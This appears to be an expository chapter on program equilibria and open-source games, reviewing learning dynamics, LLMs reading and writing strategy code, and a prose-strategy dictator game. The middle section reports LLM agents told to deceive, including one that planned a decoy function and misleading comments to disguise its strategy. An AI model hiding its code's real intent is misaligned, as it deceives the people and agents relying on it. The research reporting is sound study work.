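A programmer can think of a conditional program in one step, but a simple learning agent makes small changes to its strategy, each chosen to raise its payoff against the opponent's current strategy. In the ordinary one-round game, such an agent always learns to defect. When programs are visible, the result can depend on the two learners' initial strategies.

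In a variant of the ε-grounded FairBot, each program cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise, it either copies the opponent's simulated move or defects, and the learner adjusts how often it copies. Let t be Column's copying rate, and let a and b be the overall probabilities that Row and Column cooperate.

1. If Row cooperates slightly more often, the direct effect on its payoff is a loss of 1 + b for each unit of extra cooperation.
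2. Column's simulations of Row then end in cooperation more often, so b rises by 0.99t for each unit.
3. Each unit of extra cooperation from Column is worth 4 − a to Row.
4. Row therefore learns to copy more often if 0.99t(4 − a) is greater than 1 + b, and less often if it is smaller.

When both programs rarely cooperate, a and b are close to zero and the condition is roughly that t exceeds one quarter. In the exact calculation, two learners that both start with t above about 26% copy more and more until they always cooperate, while two that both start below it copy less and less until they defect 99% of the time. The neural networks trained on a similarity score had a similar problem, since most of their cooperation depended on suitable pretraining.

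A learner can also take into account how the other player learns. A learner using LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", predicts how the opponent will next adjust its strategy and chooses its own adjustment partly to influence the opponent's. It does this to change the strategy the opponent will use in later games, whereas a program that reads its opponent's code responds to the opponent's strategy in the current game.

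The two can work together. Suppose both learners copy 20% of the time, a rate at which both would normally drift towards defection. If Row raises its rate to 30%, Column gains by copying more often. Row loses very little at first, and recovers the loss once Column's rate has risen far enough.

If agents can't see each other's programs, anticipating the other's learning doesn't help them cooperate in a single round. By defecting instead of cooperating, Column gains 1 if Row defects and 2 if Row cooperates. The more Row cooperates, the faster Column learns to defect, so a Row that anticipates this has one more reason to defect.

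### Reading a strategy from its code

Language models can write and revise whole programs, so they don't have to move towards a conditional strategy in small steps. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library of Python code. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. The model had to read each one and say whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answer came from running the program.

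A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore made a masked version, which removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and a scrambled version, which replaced nearly all names with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models. The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the researchers told the other four to think step by step.

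| Model | Original code | Masked | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The better models lost only a few points without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning before answering mattered much more than the names did. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right when it had to answer at once and 79.7% when it could reason first.

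Even o4-mini misjudged about 29 of the 239 masked programs. Some of these errors may be due to chance rather than misreading. A program that defects at random 5% of the time has a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so the "correct" answer can differ from one run to the next. Consistent with this, the models did worse on programs that make random choices.

The question also leaves out how a program responds to defection, which a player needs to know when deciding whether to defect. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both count as cooperative, because both cooperate with a cooperator. PrudentBot tells the two kinds apart by how they respond to defection. None of the 239 strategies reads its opponent's code, so the models were not tested on the circularity that arises when two programs each depend on the other.

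### Ten stages of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each contest had ten stages. In each stage, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents then saw the results and could rewrite their programs. Each pairing played ten contests.

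They gave the agents one of three goals:

- Selfish agents were to maximise their score.
- Cooperative agents were to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents were to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

When an agent wrote its program for stage six, for example, it could read the opponent's program from stage five but not the one for stage six. Only the agent's program, once running, received the opponent's stage-six program and could respond to it. This makes exact matching of texts a poor strategy. An agent that copied the opponent's last program to pass a copy test could fail because the opponent had since rewritten that program.

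In the first stage, many programs analysed the opponent's code while they played, but far fewer did so in later stages. The programs for the prisoner's dilemma also became simpler from stage to stage, as the agents moved to variants of tit-for-tat that depended only on earlier moves. The agents still reacted to each other between stages. GPT-4o, which was used to classify their strategies, labelled only 9.9% of cases as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

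Much of the cooperation here probably came from repetition, since tit-for-tat needs no access to code. The experiment compares agents with different goals, but all of them could see code, so it can't show how much seeing code contributed. A program that reads code does have one clear advantage in a match of known length, because it can detect a planned defection that the earlier moves don't reveal. For example, a player who copies tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27.

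Every type of agent generally did best against cooperative opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones, but the cooperative agents' losses were moderate, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

The set-up may partly explain why deception failed. In a second game, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. In one contest, a deceptive agent identified that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would try each possible move, work out the opponent's reply and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned a decoy function and comments describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule.

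The finished program looked ahead as planned but contained neither the decoy nor the comments. The coding instructions had forbidden comments. The program also received the opponent's current code but never used it, relying instead on the opponent still following the rule from the previous stage.

GPT-4o classified programs as "feints" if it judged them to be mainly intended to mislead. Only deceptive agents produced feints with any frequency. But GPT-4o saw the agents' private plans as well as their code, so it could have counted deception that appeared in a plan but not in the program the opponent read.

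### Which goals survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs between the three types of agent into the replicator dynamics to see which goals would last. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. They suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game has no equally simple way to reciprocate.

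They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation is too limited to support that term. A program equilibrium has to withstand every other program. The calculation considered only invaders with one of the other two goals, and each "strategy" was an instruction from which Kimi K2 wrote many different programs. A stable population of cooperative agents might still lose to agents given a fourth kind of instruction, or to a single well-designed program.

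A smaller experiment came closer to the problem of agreeing on a text. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently and was told to make each cooperate with opponents whose code seemed similar, using simple tools such as keyword searches. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These results would fit about eight matches in which both programs cooperated from the start.

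Under an exact copy test, two independently written programs would almost certainly have defected. Whether the programs recognised each other as similar is less clear. The instructions also recommended tit-for-tat as a fallback and suggested cooperating at first, and two programs that followed only this advice would cooperate in every round.

### Strategies written in prose

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Here the dictator has 60 units and can either share them equally or take everything. Each player's strategy is a short document, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document.

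The language models in this study acted as judges that carried out the strategies, not as players. For each pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 received both strategy documents, applied the dictator's strategy to the recipient's and answered "share" or "take". As with submitted programs, the document that others read also determines the decision.

Glass assumes that extra money is worth less to a player who already has a lot. On the scale used, 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43. Every pair meets twice, with each player as dictator once, and the combined payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma:

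- 7.55 for taking from a player who shares
- 6.87 each if both share
- 4.11 each if both take
- 3.43 for sharing with a player who takes.

The dilemma is mild. Its strength is about 0.25 by the measure Song and colleagues used in their simulations, compared with 1 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Nine strategies, which together run to about 500 words, played each other and copies of themselves.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares with how many | How many share with it | Score |
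|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are generous to selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Others who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those whose documents seem cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
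| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

A strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so its score depends mainly on how many strategies share with it. Selfish never gives anything away as dictator, but it comes last because only Generous shares with it.

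When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows both mutual sharing and mutual taking, as with any two players who copy each other. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to imagine a population of Mirrors, it decided they would share and compared the rule to tit-for-tat. Glass accepts that the rule doesn't logically require this answer, but defends it as what the author probably intended. Cooperation between Mirrors therefore depends partly on a judge that interprets ambiguous rules generously.

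GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78. The disagreements all concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as too generous to selfish players. This is good evidence that current models can apply short, sincere documents consistently. None of the nine documents was written to mislead the judge, so the tournament doesn't show how well a conditional strategy would work against one that was.

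Two strategies can take from each other even though both reward cooperation. The Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous subsidises selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from it in turn. The coalition and Chivalry each earn 4.11 from these encounters instead of 6.87.

Glass also modelled a population in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under strong selection, the population settled in one of two states. About 80% of random starting populations ended up split equally among Mirror, the Cooperation coalition and the Conditional cooperator, with almost no unconditional sharers left. The rest reached a mixture in which Chivalry protected Generous and the coalition nearly died out. Almost all players shared in both states, so average payoffs differed by only 0.3%.

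These results depend on the nine strategies available and on how much sharing is worth to each player compared with taking everything. If it were worth less than half as much, Selfish would dominate the population instead. Glass points out that this cannot happen as long as each extra unit of money is worth no more to a player than the one before.

Glass cites a 2026 benchmark, *CoopEval*, as evidence that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-round games. Glass suggests that the same models would cooperate conditionally if they could read the opponent's policy. The dictator tournament doesn't test that prediction, because its models applied strategies and never had to choose one.
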